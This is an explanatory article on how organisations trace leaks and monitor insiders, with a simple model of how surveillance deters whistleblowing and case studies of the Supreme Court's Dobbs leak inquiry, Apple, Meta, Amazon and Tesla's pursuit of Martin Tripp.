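# Leak investigations and insider-threat monitoring turned against would-be whistleblowers

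## How organisations trace leaks, and why this matters for exposing hidden wrongdoing

A leak investigation, usually run by a security team, tries to find out who disclosed a particular piece of an organisation's internal information. Insider-threat monitoring continuously records and analyses what staff do on an employer's systems, to detect harm by people with authorised access. Companies and governments use both against theft, spying and careless handling of data. But the same records can also identify an employee who has told a regulator about a fraud, and employees who know about the records may decide to say nothing. The problem is most serious when only a few insiders could expose the wrongdoing, such as a falsified safety test or, in an extreme case, a secret attempt by an AI company's leaders to gain power they could not gain openly.

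### Leaks, whistleblowing and espionage

A leak is any disclosure of internal information to outsiders without permission, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Whistleblowers often leak nothing, because they can report to a manager or a company lawyer. Many leaks, such as those about upcoming products or boardroom manoeuvres, expose no wrongdoing. Espionage is the secret collection of confidential information for a party that wants an advantage from it, typically a foreign state or a competitor. "Protected disclosure" is a legal term for a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Retaliation here means dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or any other harm done to someone for reporting.

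These distinctions depend mostly on purpose, but monitoring tools record acts. Suppose an engineer copies forty files to a personal drive late one evening and then messages an address outside the company. The log will show the account name, file names, time and address. The entries would be roughly the same whether the engineer was selling the files to a competitor, taking them to a regulator or planning to finish some work at home. The address is sometimes a clue, but it probably exposes whistleblowers more often than spies, because spies have training and good reason to disguise where the files are going.

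Rex Booth, security chief at the software firm SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. He does not include employees who copy files for a good reason among these possibilities.

Official definitions have a similar gap. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider threat as the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. It lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" as a harmful behaviour, alongside espionage, terrorism and sabotage. The *insider threat* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, also groups espionage with unauthorised disclosure. CISA attributes deliberate threats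 to personal gain or a wish to harm the organisation, often out of grievance. Someone who goes to a newspaper to stop a danger to the public fits the listed behaviour but neither motive.

Still, employers have strong reasons to monitor, and a company that kept no records would fail people who rely on it. Liu and Kuhn (2010) point out in *Data Loss Prevention* that customers, business partners, regulators and shareholders all expect a firm to protect the sensitive data it holds, and that a loss can bring lawsuits as well as competitive damage. CISA describes insiders who stole proprietary data hoping to advance their careers, criminals who recruit employees to help with fraud, and governments that spy on companies. If a hospital doesn't record who opens which file, a patient has little hope of finding out that a neighbour on the staff has been reading their medical history.

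### The records and the tools

The basic record is the access log, which shows which account opened, copied or printed a file, and when. Employers commonly keep these logs, especially in defence and national security (Fortune, 2017), but usually nobody reads them.

Data-loss prevention software acts while the employee is still working. TechTarget's *What is data loss prevention (DLP)?* explains that the software classifies content and applies automatic rules to it. A rule might block an email with a customer list attached, or raise an alert when someone moves a confidential file to a memory stick. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes continuous monitoring of how people use, send and store the data that the rules pick out.

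Newer products combine these signals into a judgement about a person. Texas A&M University's *Insider Risk Management* describes how one Microsoft product works. The system takes in audit logs, data-loss alerts and personnel data, machine-learning models score each pattern of behaviour, and human reviewers examine the high-scoring cases. According to Microsoft, scoring starts only after a triggering event, such as a serious data-loss alert or, under the policy for departing staff, a termination date from the personnel system. Microsoft replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default, which guards against casual snooping, but investigators must eventually identify a user if the organisation is to take action against them. An employee who decides to resign over misconduct and copies the evidence first could set off both triggers.

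In a canary trap, the employer gives each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Tom Clancy coined the name in a 1987 novel, but intelligence agencies had used the method for years. In 2008 a blog published a letter from a "Tesla insider" revealing that the carmaker had only about $9 million in cash. Elon Musk later wrote that Tesla found the author by sending everyone an apparently identical email with either one or two spaces between sentences. Each extra sentence doubles the number of possible versions, so nine sentences allow 2⁹ = 512, enough for each of Tesla's employees, then fewer than 400, to receive a unique one (The Intercept, 2022).

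It is doubtful that Tesla caught the author this way. A biography of Musk credits a search of printer logs, and two news outlets reported that fingerprints from a printout played a part. Retyping a document removes the spacing this method relies on, but it leaves differences in wording, such as "I am" in one copy and "I'm" in another. Tesla reportedly also tried a trap based on wording, which failed when the company's general counsel forwarded his copy to the whole staff.

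### A leak investigation, step by step

The US Supreme Court's *Statement of the Court Concerning the Leak Investigation* (2023) describes in unusual detail how such an inquiry works. In May 2022 the news site Politico published a draft of the court's majority opinion in *Dobbs*, the abortion case. The court's Marshal, who heads its security staff, had to find out who had leaked it.

The Marshal's team began by listing everyone who had access to the draft. Seventy people had received it by email on 10 February, and eight more in March. Two others had opened it electronically by other means, and two could have seen paper copies, for a total of 82 employees besides the justices.

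Investigators next checked the logs from the draft's first circulation to its publication for any sign that someone had emailed it outside the court, saved it to a portable drive or printed it. They collected court laptops and phones from everyone with access, and asked staff for the call and text records of their personal phones. Those asked provided the records voluntarily, according to the report.

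Then the team held 126 interviews with 97 employees. Interviewers warned that refusing to answer could lead to dismissal, and each employee signed a sworn statement denying the leak, under threat of prosecution if it was false.

Two details of the investigation are especially relevant to whistleblowers. Investigators checked employees' legal research history for searches on whether disclosing confidential case information was legal, reasoning that such a search might reveal an intention to leak, but a careful whistleblower would also look this up. They also paid close attention to staff with "attributes associated with insider-threat behavior", including a disgruntled attitude and anger at the court's decision, although people who discover serious wrongdoing at work are often angry about it.

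Despite these efforts, the team could not identify anyone, even on the balance of probabilities. Too many people had the draft, the system "lacked substantial logging and search functions", and many desk printers kept only a list of their last 60 documents. The Marshal recommended narrower distribution and better tracking of printing, which would make a future leaker easier to identify. Better records helped narrow the search in a 2017 case. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, by an FBI agent (Garrick, 2017), reported that six people had printed a leaked intelligence report and that only one of them had been in email contact with the news outlet that received it. Cameras can fill gaps in the logs. After CNN obtained footage of a plane crash in Washington, an investigator reviewed surveillance video and workstation access records and identified a dispatch worker who had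 filmed the scenes on a personal phone (The Intercept, 2025).

The US Justice Department prefers to investigate leaks of secrets that few people knew, because it can find the leaker more easily, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *How do leak investigations work?* Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 23 to 55 leaks a year to the department. It investigated two to nine a year, and about half of those investigations produced a suspect. These figures are old and concern classified information, so they are weak evidence about a company today that logs every click.

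Private employers follow much the same steps, often with outside help. *Leak of Information Investigations*, by the investigation firm Kroll, describes a boardroom leak that moved a share price, in which the firm persuaded everyone relevant to let it copy their personal and company phones. K2 Integrity, another investigation firm, advises clients to bring in lawyers and independent investigators early, partly to find out whether whistleblower protections apply. This advice is sensible, but the client decides whether to follow it and may be the person with something to hide. Even the Supreme Court's leak inquiry was gentler with those at the top. ABA Journal's *SCOTUS justices were questioned but not implicated in Dobbs leak probe* reported that the Marshal did not ask the justices for sworn statements.

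Investigations that identify someone usually end in dismissal. An employer who only wants the person gone can avoid a prosecution, which would require proof beyond reasonable doubt and might require confirming the secret in open court. Musk wrote that the people Tesla caught in 2008 "were invited to further their career elsewhere", and added, according to NDTV, that the company had been too busy surviving to sue. More recently, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

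### Identification and deterrence

Whether monitoring can identify a whistleblower after a disclosure depends on how good the records are. Monitoring can also deter a would-be whistleblower who believes the records are good, even if they are not. The Supreme Court's logs were poor, but a clerk considering a leak in April 2022 had no obvious way of knowing that.

Employers are generally open about wanting monitoring to act as a deterrent. CISA's guide for employers recommends signed acknowledgements of monitoring and regular on-screen reminders that the systems are active, according to ASIS International's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Insider Threat Prevention, Mitigation*. The agency revised the guide in September 2026, adding material on remote work and hostile departures, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Monitoring notices can deter whistleblowers as well as thieves, although telling staff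 about surveillance is fairer than hiding it. The deterrent effect is hard to measure because logs don't record the reports people decide not to make.

A simple model shows where monitoring enters the decision. Let *p* be the chance that a report works, meaning that someone stops or exposes the wrongdoing, and *V* the value the employee places on that. Let *q* be the chance that the employer identifies the reporter, and *C* the cost to the reporter if so. The employee reports if

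*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*.

In an invented example, *p* = 0.3, *V* = 100 and *C* = 60. If *q* is 0.2, *pV* is 30 and *qC* is 12, so the employee reports. If new monitoring raises *q* to 0.6, *qC* rises to 36 and the same employee stays silent, although the wrongdoing is just as bad.

Monitoring may also lower *p*. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that those who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and their evidence was convincing. Software that blocks the copying of files can leave an employee without documents to support their account. The survey is decades older than such software, so the claim that monitoring lowers *p* is an inference from its results.

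The model is crude. Some people report out of duty, without making this calculation. Others report under their own names, so *q* is 1 and the decision depends on *C*, which laws against retaliation try to reduce.

The public usually needs at least one person to report. Suppose ten people know a secret and each will report with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If monitoring halves each person's probability to 0.1, the chance of silence rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is more than three times as high. The halving is assumed for illustration, and nobody has measured the actual effect.

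With five people instead of ten, the same halving raises the chance of silence from 33% to 59%. A small circle also makes each member easier to identify, which raises *q* and presumably makes each of them even less likely to speak up. Leaders who restrict a secret to a few people therefore benefit in both ways, and they can describe the restriction, often truthfully, as good security.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the ten colleagues decide independently. Colleagues share a manager and hear the same story about the last person who lost a job. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of silence would be 80% without the monitoring and 90% with it, so shared fear makes silence much more likely even before monitoring is added. But if the ten agreed that one of them would go to the regulator, they could bring the chance of silence close to zero, provided they could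 talk somewhere the employer does not log.

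## Apple, Meta and Amazon: leak hunting as routine practice

Unlike the Supreme Court's Marshal, who investigated a single leak, some large technology companies employ permanent teams to prevent leaks and find whoever is responsible. Outsiders know most about Apple's team, mainly because employees have leaked its warnings.

### Apple's Global Security team

In 2017 Apple called about 100 employees to an hour-long briefing on stopping leakers, and someone passed a recording to The Outline. The site's article, *Leaked recording*, describes a Global Security team with investigators around the world, some of whom had worked for the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Secret Service or the military. One group, New Product Security, works mainly on the supply chain. Another places staff inside some product teams to help colleagues keep secrets. When information still leaks, investigators under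 Lee Freedman, a former computer-crime prosecutor, look for the source. One search for a leaker on an Apple campus took them three years.

Apple's biggest leaks came from Chinese factories, where workers smuggled out parts and sold them. Metal casings fetched the most because they showed what the finished product would look like. David Rice, the head of Global Security, said some thieves had earned up to a year's salary. In 2013 Apple bought back about 19,000 casings before it announced the iPhone 5C, and another 11,000 before the phones reached customers. By 2017 it was screening everyone who entered or left 40 factories, about 2.7 million checks a day.

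A campus employee can leak a product's features without carrying anything out of the building, so the work there depends more on investigation. The speakers described two people Apple caught in 2016, one from the online store and one who had worked on iTunes for about six years. Both had given information to bloggers. One had started talking to a journalist on Twitter, and the other was already friends with a reporter.

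Freedman told the audience that leakers "look just like you guys". He said some had leaked after a bad performance review, but often they were excited about a product and said too much. If he is right, the Supreme Court's investigators may have gained little by paying special attention to disgruntled staff.

Rice also said that employees were free to talk about their pay or a bad boss, and to go to law enforcement if the company was doing something illegal. The strict prohibitions covered unreleased products and services. He denied that Apple had a "Big Brother culture" and said that nobody on his team read emails.

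In April 2018 Apple posted a long memo about leaks on its internal blog, and the memo reached reporters too. Fortune's *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018) reproduces the text. Apple wrote that it had caught 29 leakers in 2017, among them employees, contractors and people at suppliers, and that 12 of them had faced arrest. It described several cases:

- An employee told a reporter about a confidential meeting on Apple's software plans. Hundreds of engineers had attended and thousands more had received details, but Apple identified and dismissed him. He told investigators he had thought nobody would find out.
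- Another employee sent the press a link to the finished but unreleased iOS 11, which revealed the iPhone X. Apple identified the person within days.
- Several employees had been feeding product details to a blogger at the news site 9to5Mac. Apple's digital forensics helped to catch them.

In the first case, Apple found the leaker, whereas the Supreme Court failed to find one among 82 employees. Apple did not explain how it found the man. It may have had better records than the Court, or he may have been careless.

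Warren Braunig, a trade-secrets lawyer quoted by MacDailyNews (2018), thought it unlikely that the 12 arrests had anything to do with employees talking to reporters. He said that talking to a reporter probably breaks a confidentiality agreement but is not a crime, whereas stealing trade secrets for a competitor or hacking into Apple's systems is. Apple called all of these "leaking", so an employee reading the memo could easily conclude that talking to a journalist might lead to jail.

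These examples all involve ordinary trade secrecy. Apple argued that early news of a product reduces sales of the current model and gives rivals more time to respond, and the public loses little by waiting a few months for the news. The harder cases at Apple concern its written rules, which covered much more than unreleased products.

### Apple's confidentiality rules and the labour board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the US agency that protects employees' right to discuss working conditions and act together. In 2024 its prosecutors challenged many of Apple's policies. According to the NLRB's *Complaint and Notice of Hearing*, an Apple intranet page had defined confidential information as "anything not explicitly, publicly, or purposefully disclosed by Apple" since at least April 2021. Rice had told staff in 2017 that a belief very similar to this definition was a myth.

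Apple's confidentiality agreement also counted information about pay, training and recruiting as proprietary, although a footnote preserved the right to speak about wages, hours and working conditions. The conduct policy told employees never to disclose business information without checking with a manager. It also required them to report legal violations to a manager, the personnel team, the legal department or the business conduct office, all internal to Apple. In August 2022 Apple added a clearer statement that staff may speak freely about harassment, discrimination and other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful.

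The complaint arose from a charge by Ashley Gjovik, an engineering programme manager whom Apple dismissed in September 2021. Apple accused her of disclosing confidential product information. She had publicly complained about harassment and workplace safety, and she called the dismissal retaliation. Her case shows that disclosures can be hard to sort into one category, since the same person may reveal information about both a product and how the company treats people.

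The NLRB docket, *Apple Inc*, records Gjovik's charge in October 2021 and a settlement on 4 April 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal* (2025), Apple agreed not to enforce its definition of "proprietary information" and to clarify its confidentiality terms for employees nationwide. Gjovik later accused Apple of unlawful surveillance and of breaking the settlement in a new charge, *NLRB Charge Cover Letter* (2026), which gives only her side.

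In a separate case in September 2021, Apple's managers answered questions at a company-wide meeting about pay equity and the company's response to a Texas anti-abortion law, and accounts of the meeting appeared in the press. Tim Cook, then chief executive, told all staff in an email, which also leaked, that Apple was doing everything it could to identify the leakers. He wrote that Apple would not accept leaks of any confidential material, including product secrets and what was said in closed meetings. This put employees who told reporters how Apple had answered questions about unequal pay in the same category as those who leaked product secrets.

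In January 2025 the board's prosecutors alleged that Cook's email had interfered with workers' rights. They also alleged that Apple had surveilled staff, or made them think it was, and had unlawfully fired Janneke Parrish, a leader of the #AppleToo employee movement. They withdrew these claims in September 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. By then President Trump had replaced the board's general counsel, who decides which cases to pursue, and the acting replacement took a narrower view of employees' rights. A regional director wrote that the agency had "carefully investigated and considered" the claims.

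The withdrawal therefore does not settle whether the email was lawful. Parrish predicted "a very clear chilling effect", meaning that people would avoid lawful speech for fear of punishment. She is an interested party, but it is at least plausible that employees noticed. According to a correction in Engadget's *US labor board drops allegation that Apple's CEO violated employees' rights* (2025), charges by another former employee, Cher Scarlett, about the suppression of wage discussions were still active.

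### Personal phones and iCloud accounts

Amar Bhakta, who managed digital advertising technology at Apple, sued the company in December 2024 while still working there. He used a California law, the Private Attorneys General Act, that lets an employee seek penalties on the state's behalf. Bhakta's *PAGA Complaint* (2024) sets out how, in his account, an employee's private data comes within Apple's reach:

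1. Apple requires staff to use Apple devices for work, but limits personal use of the phones it issues. Most people therefore use their own iPhone.
2. Apple installs software on that phone, which makes it an "Apple-managed" device.
3. Work tools need an account on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. A phone can have only one primary account, so the employee's personal account also becomes the work account.
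4. Apple's policy allows it to search any data stored on a managed device, including photos, notes and emails. Through iCloud, that can include material from other devices in the household.

Bhakta also alleges that Apple claims a right to take back shares an employee has earned if they disclose confidential information. In the model of the whistleblower's decision, the iCloud arrangement would raise *q*, the chance that the employer identifies the reporter, and the share rule would raise *C*, the cost to the reporter. *C* could be very large for a well-paid engineer who has accumulated shares for years.

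The complaint offers stronger evidence of what Apple may do than of what it has done. Bhakta's own grievances are that Apple refused to let him speak publicly about digital advertising and made him edit his LinkedIn profile. He does not describe investigators reading his messages. He also quotes a policy in which Apple promises not to look at private iCloud data except as other agreements allow, and calls it deceptive because those agreements allow so much. *A current Apple employee is suing the company* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Apple rejected the claims and said it trains every employee annually on the right to discuss wages, hours and working conditions.

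The distinction may not matter much for deterrence, since employees cannot tell how often Apple uses its search policy. The board's complaint quotes the same policy and adds that someone who refuses a search can lose their job.

Daily Journal's *'New-fangled' resolution considered in Apple PAGA lawsuit* (May 2025) covers what appears to be the same case. A judge had put off deciding whether to send the two sides to an early evaluation conference, a new procedure meant to resolve such claims quickly. The court was still far from deciding whether Apple had broken the law.

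Mixing personal and work accounts, which may expose an employee's family photos to a search, has also hurt Apple. Mendes (2026), in *Apple's secrecy efforts partly undermined by lax work iCloud policy*, summarises a report that some former employees kept access to confidential files long after they left, because the files were in their personal accounts. In a July 2026 lawsuit, Apple had accused OpenAI, two former Apple employees and io Products, the hardware company of former Apple designer Jony Ive, of stealing trade secrets. Mendes notes that the report could weaken Apple's claim to have protected those secrets carefully.

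### Meta

Facebook, now Meta, shares far more information with its staff than Apple does, and relies more on finding the people who leak it. In March 2018 The Guardian reported the case of an employee who went to what his manager had presented as a meeting about a promotion and found the company's internal investigators waiting. They had records of a screenshot he had taken and of links he had clicked or hovered over. They also strongly implied that they had seen his chats with a journalist from before he joined the company. The newspaper described what he had leaked as innocuous. Facebook replied that companies routinely use business records in workplace investigations.

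This is one anonymous person's account, but the detail about hovering is useful because people move a cursor across a link without thinking, whereas they take a screenshot deliberately. Records that detailed would make it hard for an employee even to look around for evidence of wrongdoing without leaving a trace.

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained at an all-staff meeting that everything he said leaked. After a recording of his complaint leaked, Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, sent staff a memo warning that the company would fire leakers. The Verge promptly obtained the memo (Pringle 2025, *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel*). In a leaked recording of a February meeting, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that Meta was "making progress on catching people".

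Later that month Meta announced that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to fire more, according to *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025). Dave Arnold, a spokesperson, told The Verge that leaking internal information breaks company policy "no matter the intent".

Meta did not explain how it had identified the 20 or what each had disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were passing on gossip, product plans or evidence of harm. Some of the material leaking from Meta at the time was plainly newsworthy, since the company was replacing its fact-checkers and rewriting its moderation rules for services that billions of people use. But a leak can be newsworthy without revealing wrongdoing. A chief executive may reasonably want to discuss a half-formed plan with staff before the public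 hears of it, and Zuckerberg told his employees that he wanted to be able to talk openly.

Frances Haugen's disclosures are a clearer case of public concern. In 2021 Haugen, a product manager who was leaving Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. She gave them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and The Wall Street Journal. A policy that ignores intent treats her the same as someone who tips off a blogger about a new headset. The law may protect her, but a company investigator applying the policy has no reason to ask why she copied the files.

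Relations between Meta and its staff worsened in 2026. The company cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, and employees accused it of surveillance over a programme to train AI, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Meta paused the programme in June after a staff backlash and privacy concerns and, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026), after leaks of private staff chats. Although the programme was not meant to find leakers, employees had some reason to be wary, because a leak investigator can search records of their work that the company collected for another purpose.

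### Amazon

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's monitoring concerns worker organizing and activism rather than leaks. In September 2020 the company advertised for intelligence analysts who would track, among other things, "labor organizing threats". It withdrew the advertisements after a public outcry and called the wording an error. The following month the news site Recode published details of an internal memo about software for mapping risks to the company, including union activity. Press reports that year also said Amazon monitored internal mailing lists where employees discussed activism. France's privacy regulator later fined Amazon over its monitoring of warehouse workers' productivity.

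Employees use mailing lists to find out whether others share a concern, and can agree there that one of them will report it. An employer that monitors the lists can see such an agreement forming, and employees who suspect monitoring may never propose one.

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers at Amazon's Seattle headquarters, had helped lead a staff campaign on the company's climate policy. In spring 2020 they publicly criticised the safety of Amazon's warehouses during the pandemic and invited office staff to an online event where warehouse workers would speak. Amazon fired both that April, saying they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Tim Bray, a vice-president, resigned in protest.

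Amazon did not need a leak investigation, because Cunningham and Costa spoke under their own names, so *q* was 1 from the start. They spoke about the health of people at work in an epidemic. Amazon did not need to show that they had revealed a secret, because its policies also restricted what staff could say in public about the business and how they could use internal channels. The labour board's staff found merit in their complaint, and in September 2021 Amazon settled, agreeing to pay their lost wages and to notify employees that it could not dismiss them for organising. The settlement came more than 17 months after the two women lost their jobs, too late to help colleagues who were watching in April 2020.

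### Whether the leaks fell

Apple has the best figures, which cover thefts of metal casings. Rice told the 2017 briefing that thieves took 387 casings in 2014, 57 in 2015 and 4 in 2016, a year in which Apple made 65 million. That is a fall of 99% in two years. Rice was speaking to employees whose cooperation he wanted, and nobody outside Apple has checked the numbers, but presentation alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. It is good evidence that searching people at factory gates reduces the theft of objects, but much weaker evidence that searches reduce leaks of information, which employees can carry out in their heads.

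Rice reported that in 2016, for the first time, more leaked from Apple's campuses than from its whole supply chain. He thought campus leaks had always been frequent and became noticeable once factory leaks declined, so the comparison doesn't show that campus leaks had risen.

The leaks continued after the 2017 briefing. According to Fortune, over the following months the press published details of the iPhone X, a new Apple Watch, a television box, new iPads and a planned headset. There might have been more leaks without the briefing, but no comparison is available to test this.

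The number of leakers a company catches is a poor measure of how much leaking occurs, because it also depends on the share of leakers that investigators find. Apple's 29 could be half of 58 leakers or a tenth of 290. If the figure fell to 15 the next year, either leaking or detection might have roughly halved. The same problem applies to Meta's 20, and a company that wants to frighten its staff also has a reason to publicise a high number.

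The leaked warnings are weak evidence that leak hunts fail, because a memo sent to enough people will probably leak even if fear of dismissal deters half of the would-be leakers. Suppose a memo goes to 72,000 people, about the size of Meta's workforce in early 2025, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing it to a reporter. On average, 7.2 people will leak it, and at least one leak is almost certain. If fear of dismissal halves everyone's chance, the average falls to 3.6, but the memo still leaks about 97% of the time.

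If only five people know a secret, a similar halving can determine whether the public ever hears of it. These figures are invented and assume that each person decides independently whether to leak, but they suggest that leak hunting has the least effect on leaks from all-staff memos and meetings, which companies complain about most, and the most effect when only a handful of people know something serious.

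Some leaks also come from outside a company, where monitoring its own staff does not help. In June 2026, documents about the unreleased iPhone 18 Pro, including component details, supplier lists and photographs of prototypes, appeared on the dark web after a breach at Apple's supplier Tata, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's iPhone 18 Pro supplier list, components, and even photos* (2026).

None of the three companies has published figures that separate product leaks from disclosures about pay, safety or harm to the public. One could easily fall without the other. Freedman's typical leaker is an enthusiast who says too much to a friend and may not be thinking about the risk. Someone deciding whether to report a danger has usually thought hard about the risk, so a threat of dismissal may well silence that person first while product leaks continue.

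## Tesla and Martin Tripp: a leaker pursued as a saboteur

Apple and Meta have disclosed little about how they identify particular leakers. Tesla's pursuit of Martin Tripp, a technician at its Nevada battery factory, is much better documented, because the company's lawsuit against him put emails and police reports before a judge. *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020), a ruling by Chief Judge Miranda Du of the US District Court for the District of Nevada, sets out the undisputed facts. The claims that Tesla spied on Tripp and his colleagues come mostly from former security staff, and no court has ruled on them.

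### What Tripp gave to a reporter

Tripp joined Tesla in October 2017 and worked on an assembly line that made parts for the Model 3. Elon Musk had publicly promised to build 5,000 of these cars a week. Tripp soon came to believe the line wasted too much material. He argued with colleagues about it, complained to managers and emailed Musk twice. Musk replied at least once, writing that cutting one kind of scrap to below 1% "needs to be a hardcore goal".

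Managers disciplined Tripp at least three times for conflicts with coworkers, and in mid-May 2018 they moved him to another line. On 27 May he emailed several reporters, asking to remain anonymous. He wrote that scrap was much higher than Tesla had disclosed, that the company was further from its target than Musk had said, and that Musk's changes to speed up production had created hazards such as smoking batteries. He had already searched Tesla's production database, made charts from the results and photographed the factory with his phone.

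Linette Lopez of Business Insider published two articles using his material. The first appeared on 4 June, the day before Tesla's annual meeting. It reported that the factory was scrapping or reworking 40% of its raw materials, and that her source put the cost at $150 million, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *When Elon Musk Tried to Destroy a Tesla Whistleblower*. The second reported that new robots at the factory were not yet working. Tesla replied that high scrap rates were normal early in production and that no damaged batteries had reached finished cars.

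Tesla later called the leak revenge for Tripp's transfer. The timing fits, but his complaints about waste seem to have begun months earlier, and he could have had both a grievance and a real concern.

### How Tesla identified him

Musk ordered an investigation. Security staff searched the audit logs of the production database, a system built to run a factory, to see who had looked up the figures in the articles. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, only Tripp had retrieved the exact information in the first article. The logs therefore pointed to one person, whereas the Supreme Court's Marshal had 82 possible leakers.

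The investigators then collected laptops from Tripp and a few others for what they called a routine update, and searched the laptops for evidence. A plainclothes guard watched him on the factory floor. On 14 June a personnel officer led Tripp to a conference room where two investigators, Nicholas Gicinto and Jacob Nocon, were waiting. They let him talk for two and a half hours about his safety concerns, including punctured battery cells, without asking whether he was the source. When they told him what the logs showed, he admitted that he was.

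A canary trap would not have helped Tesla identify Tripp, because he had made the charts himself and there was no marked document to trace. In October 2022, Musk said in reply to a question on Twitter that he had caught the 2008 leaker with such a trap, using coded spaces. His biography gives a conflicting account, in which he retyped the leaked letter, printed it and searched the printer logs for a document of about the same size.

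Whichever account is right, the story of the coded spaces may help Musk deter leaks. He was about to take over Twitter, where he soon threatened leakers. The Intercept pointed out that a sender could individually mark even an email to a group address by briefly reducing the group to one member at a time. An employee who has heard this has little reason to trust any company email.

### From leak to sabotage

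Near the end of Tripp's interview, the investigators told him that what he had done was "not even close to anything bad". They may have been flattering him to keep him talking. After seeing the investigators' results, Musk emailed all staff just before midnight on 17 June about an unnamed employee's "extensive and damaging sabotage". He wrote that this person had changed the production system's code and sent sensitive data to "unknown third parties". He also wrote that many organisations wanted Tesla to die, including oil companies and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), and asked staff to report anything suspicious.

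Tesla fired Tripp on 19 June and sued him the next day. Tesla's *Complaint* (2018) accused him of hacking the production system. It also alleged that he had planted software on three colleagues' computers, so that data would keep flowing out after he left and the colleagues would look guilty.

Judge Du made no finding about the three computers, so the claim about them remains an allegation. Tripp admitted writing his own database queries, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. Du wrote that Musk's claim of direct code changes was "perhaps not precisely true", but thought the gist was accurate. She treated "sabotage" as exaggeration at most. She read Musk as meaning that an employee had done something Musk felt could harm Tesla's reputation, a description that fits almost any whistleblower.

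Well before she ruled on it, the word had shifted attention to who else was involved and who was paying. James Uelmen, a former employee and friend of Tripp's, contacted Musk and volunteered as an informer, texting Tripp to draw him out. Tripp told him he would "get some money" if he helped Lopez. Musk then asked Lopez on Twitter whether she had paid Tripp. She denied it, and in his interview Tripp had denied taking bribes.

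Tesla also used Tripp's claims about scrap and punctured cells against him in the case, listing them as false statements meant to harm the company. Some of them may have been false. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week in July, only weeks after Tripp told reporters that the target was further off than Musk admitted. The main issue before Du was whether Tripp had permission to share the data, and he conceded that he did not. Du therefore did not have to decide whether damaged cells had gone into customers' cars, and the federal court did not rule on waste or battery safety.

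### The report that he was armed

On the morning of the lawsuit, Tripp emailed Musk about "what's coming to you" for lying to the public. Musk took this as a threat, and each called the other a horrible human being. At 1:40 that afternoon, someone claiming to be a friend of Tripp's phoned a Tesla call centre and warned that he was "extremely volatile" and heavily armed. Tesla's security team alerted the police. Musk told a Guardian reporter that a caller had told Tesla Tripp was going to "come back and shoot people". According to the local sheriff, Gerald Antinoro, the caller had not said that.

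Police found Tripp in Reno that evening, unarmed and crying, and told Tesla at 7:19 p.m. that he was not a threat. Over the next two days, Tesla's press staff sent reporters a statement saying a friend had warned that Tripp would "shoot the place up". Antinoro told Bloomberg Businessweek that after he told Tesla the threat was false, the company also asked him for a press release about it. He dropped his inquiry into the call when Tesla declined to make available a colleague of Tripp's who might have made it. Tripp suggested that Musk might have been behind the call, but there is no evidence for this.

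Du accepted that nobody had used the words Tesla put in quotation marks, but she found the statements substantially true because Tesla had received a report of a threat. She described Tesla's passing on the report after the police had cleared Tripp as "an attempt to undermine Tripp's credibility". This counted in Tesla's favour because it made the report relevant to a public dispute in which Tripp and Musk were accusing each other of lying.

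### The regulator and the end of the lawsuit

Tripp made a formal complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2018 (Kelleher, 2018, *Tesla Whistleblower Ups Ante, Making a Formal Complaint With the SEC*). The agency interviewed him for several hours. A person familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg Businessweek that Tripp described data contradicting Musk's production figures. The interview shows that the SEC took some interest, but it is not a finding that his claims were true. Legal protection often depends on who receives a report, and Tripp had already gone to a journalist and lost his job before he complained to the SEC.

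Tripp also countersued for defamation at the end of July. Du dismissed those claims in September 2020. She held that by emailing reporters about a public controversy, and later feuding openly with Musk, he had become a "limited-purpose public figure", who must prove that the other side knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. His request for anonymity did not change that status. Du called the circumstances unique, so the ruling may not apply to a quieter source, but it suggests that contacting a reporter anonymously may not preserve a private person's legal protection.

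Du threw out Tesla's largest claim, for roughly $167 million. Tesla's expert had calculated that figure by adding the falls in the share price after the two articles, 20 cents and 78 cents, and multiplying the total by about 170.5 million shares. He had admitted that he could not show the articles caused the falls, and the price recovered by the next trading day.

Two other parts of Du's ruling matter more to future whistleblowers. Tripp argued that he could not have broken Nevada's computer crime law because his job gave him access to the data. Du ruled that the law also covers unauthorised use, so valid access was not a complete defence. An employee who leaks may also have to pay for the leak investigation, because Du let Tesla seek the $261,919 it said it had spent investigating Tripp. She did not decide whether that amount was reasonable.

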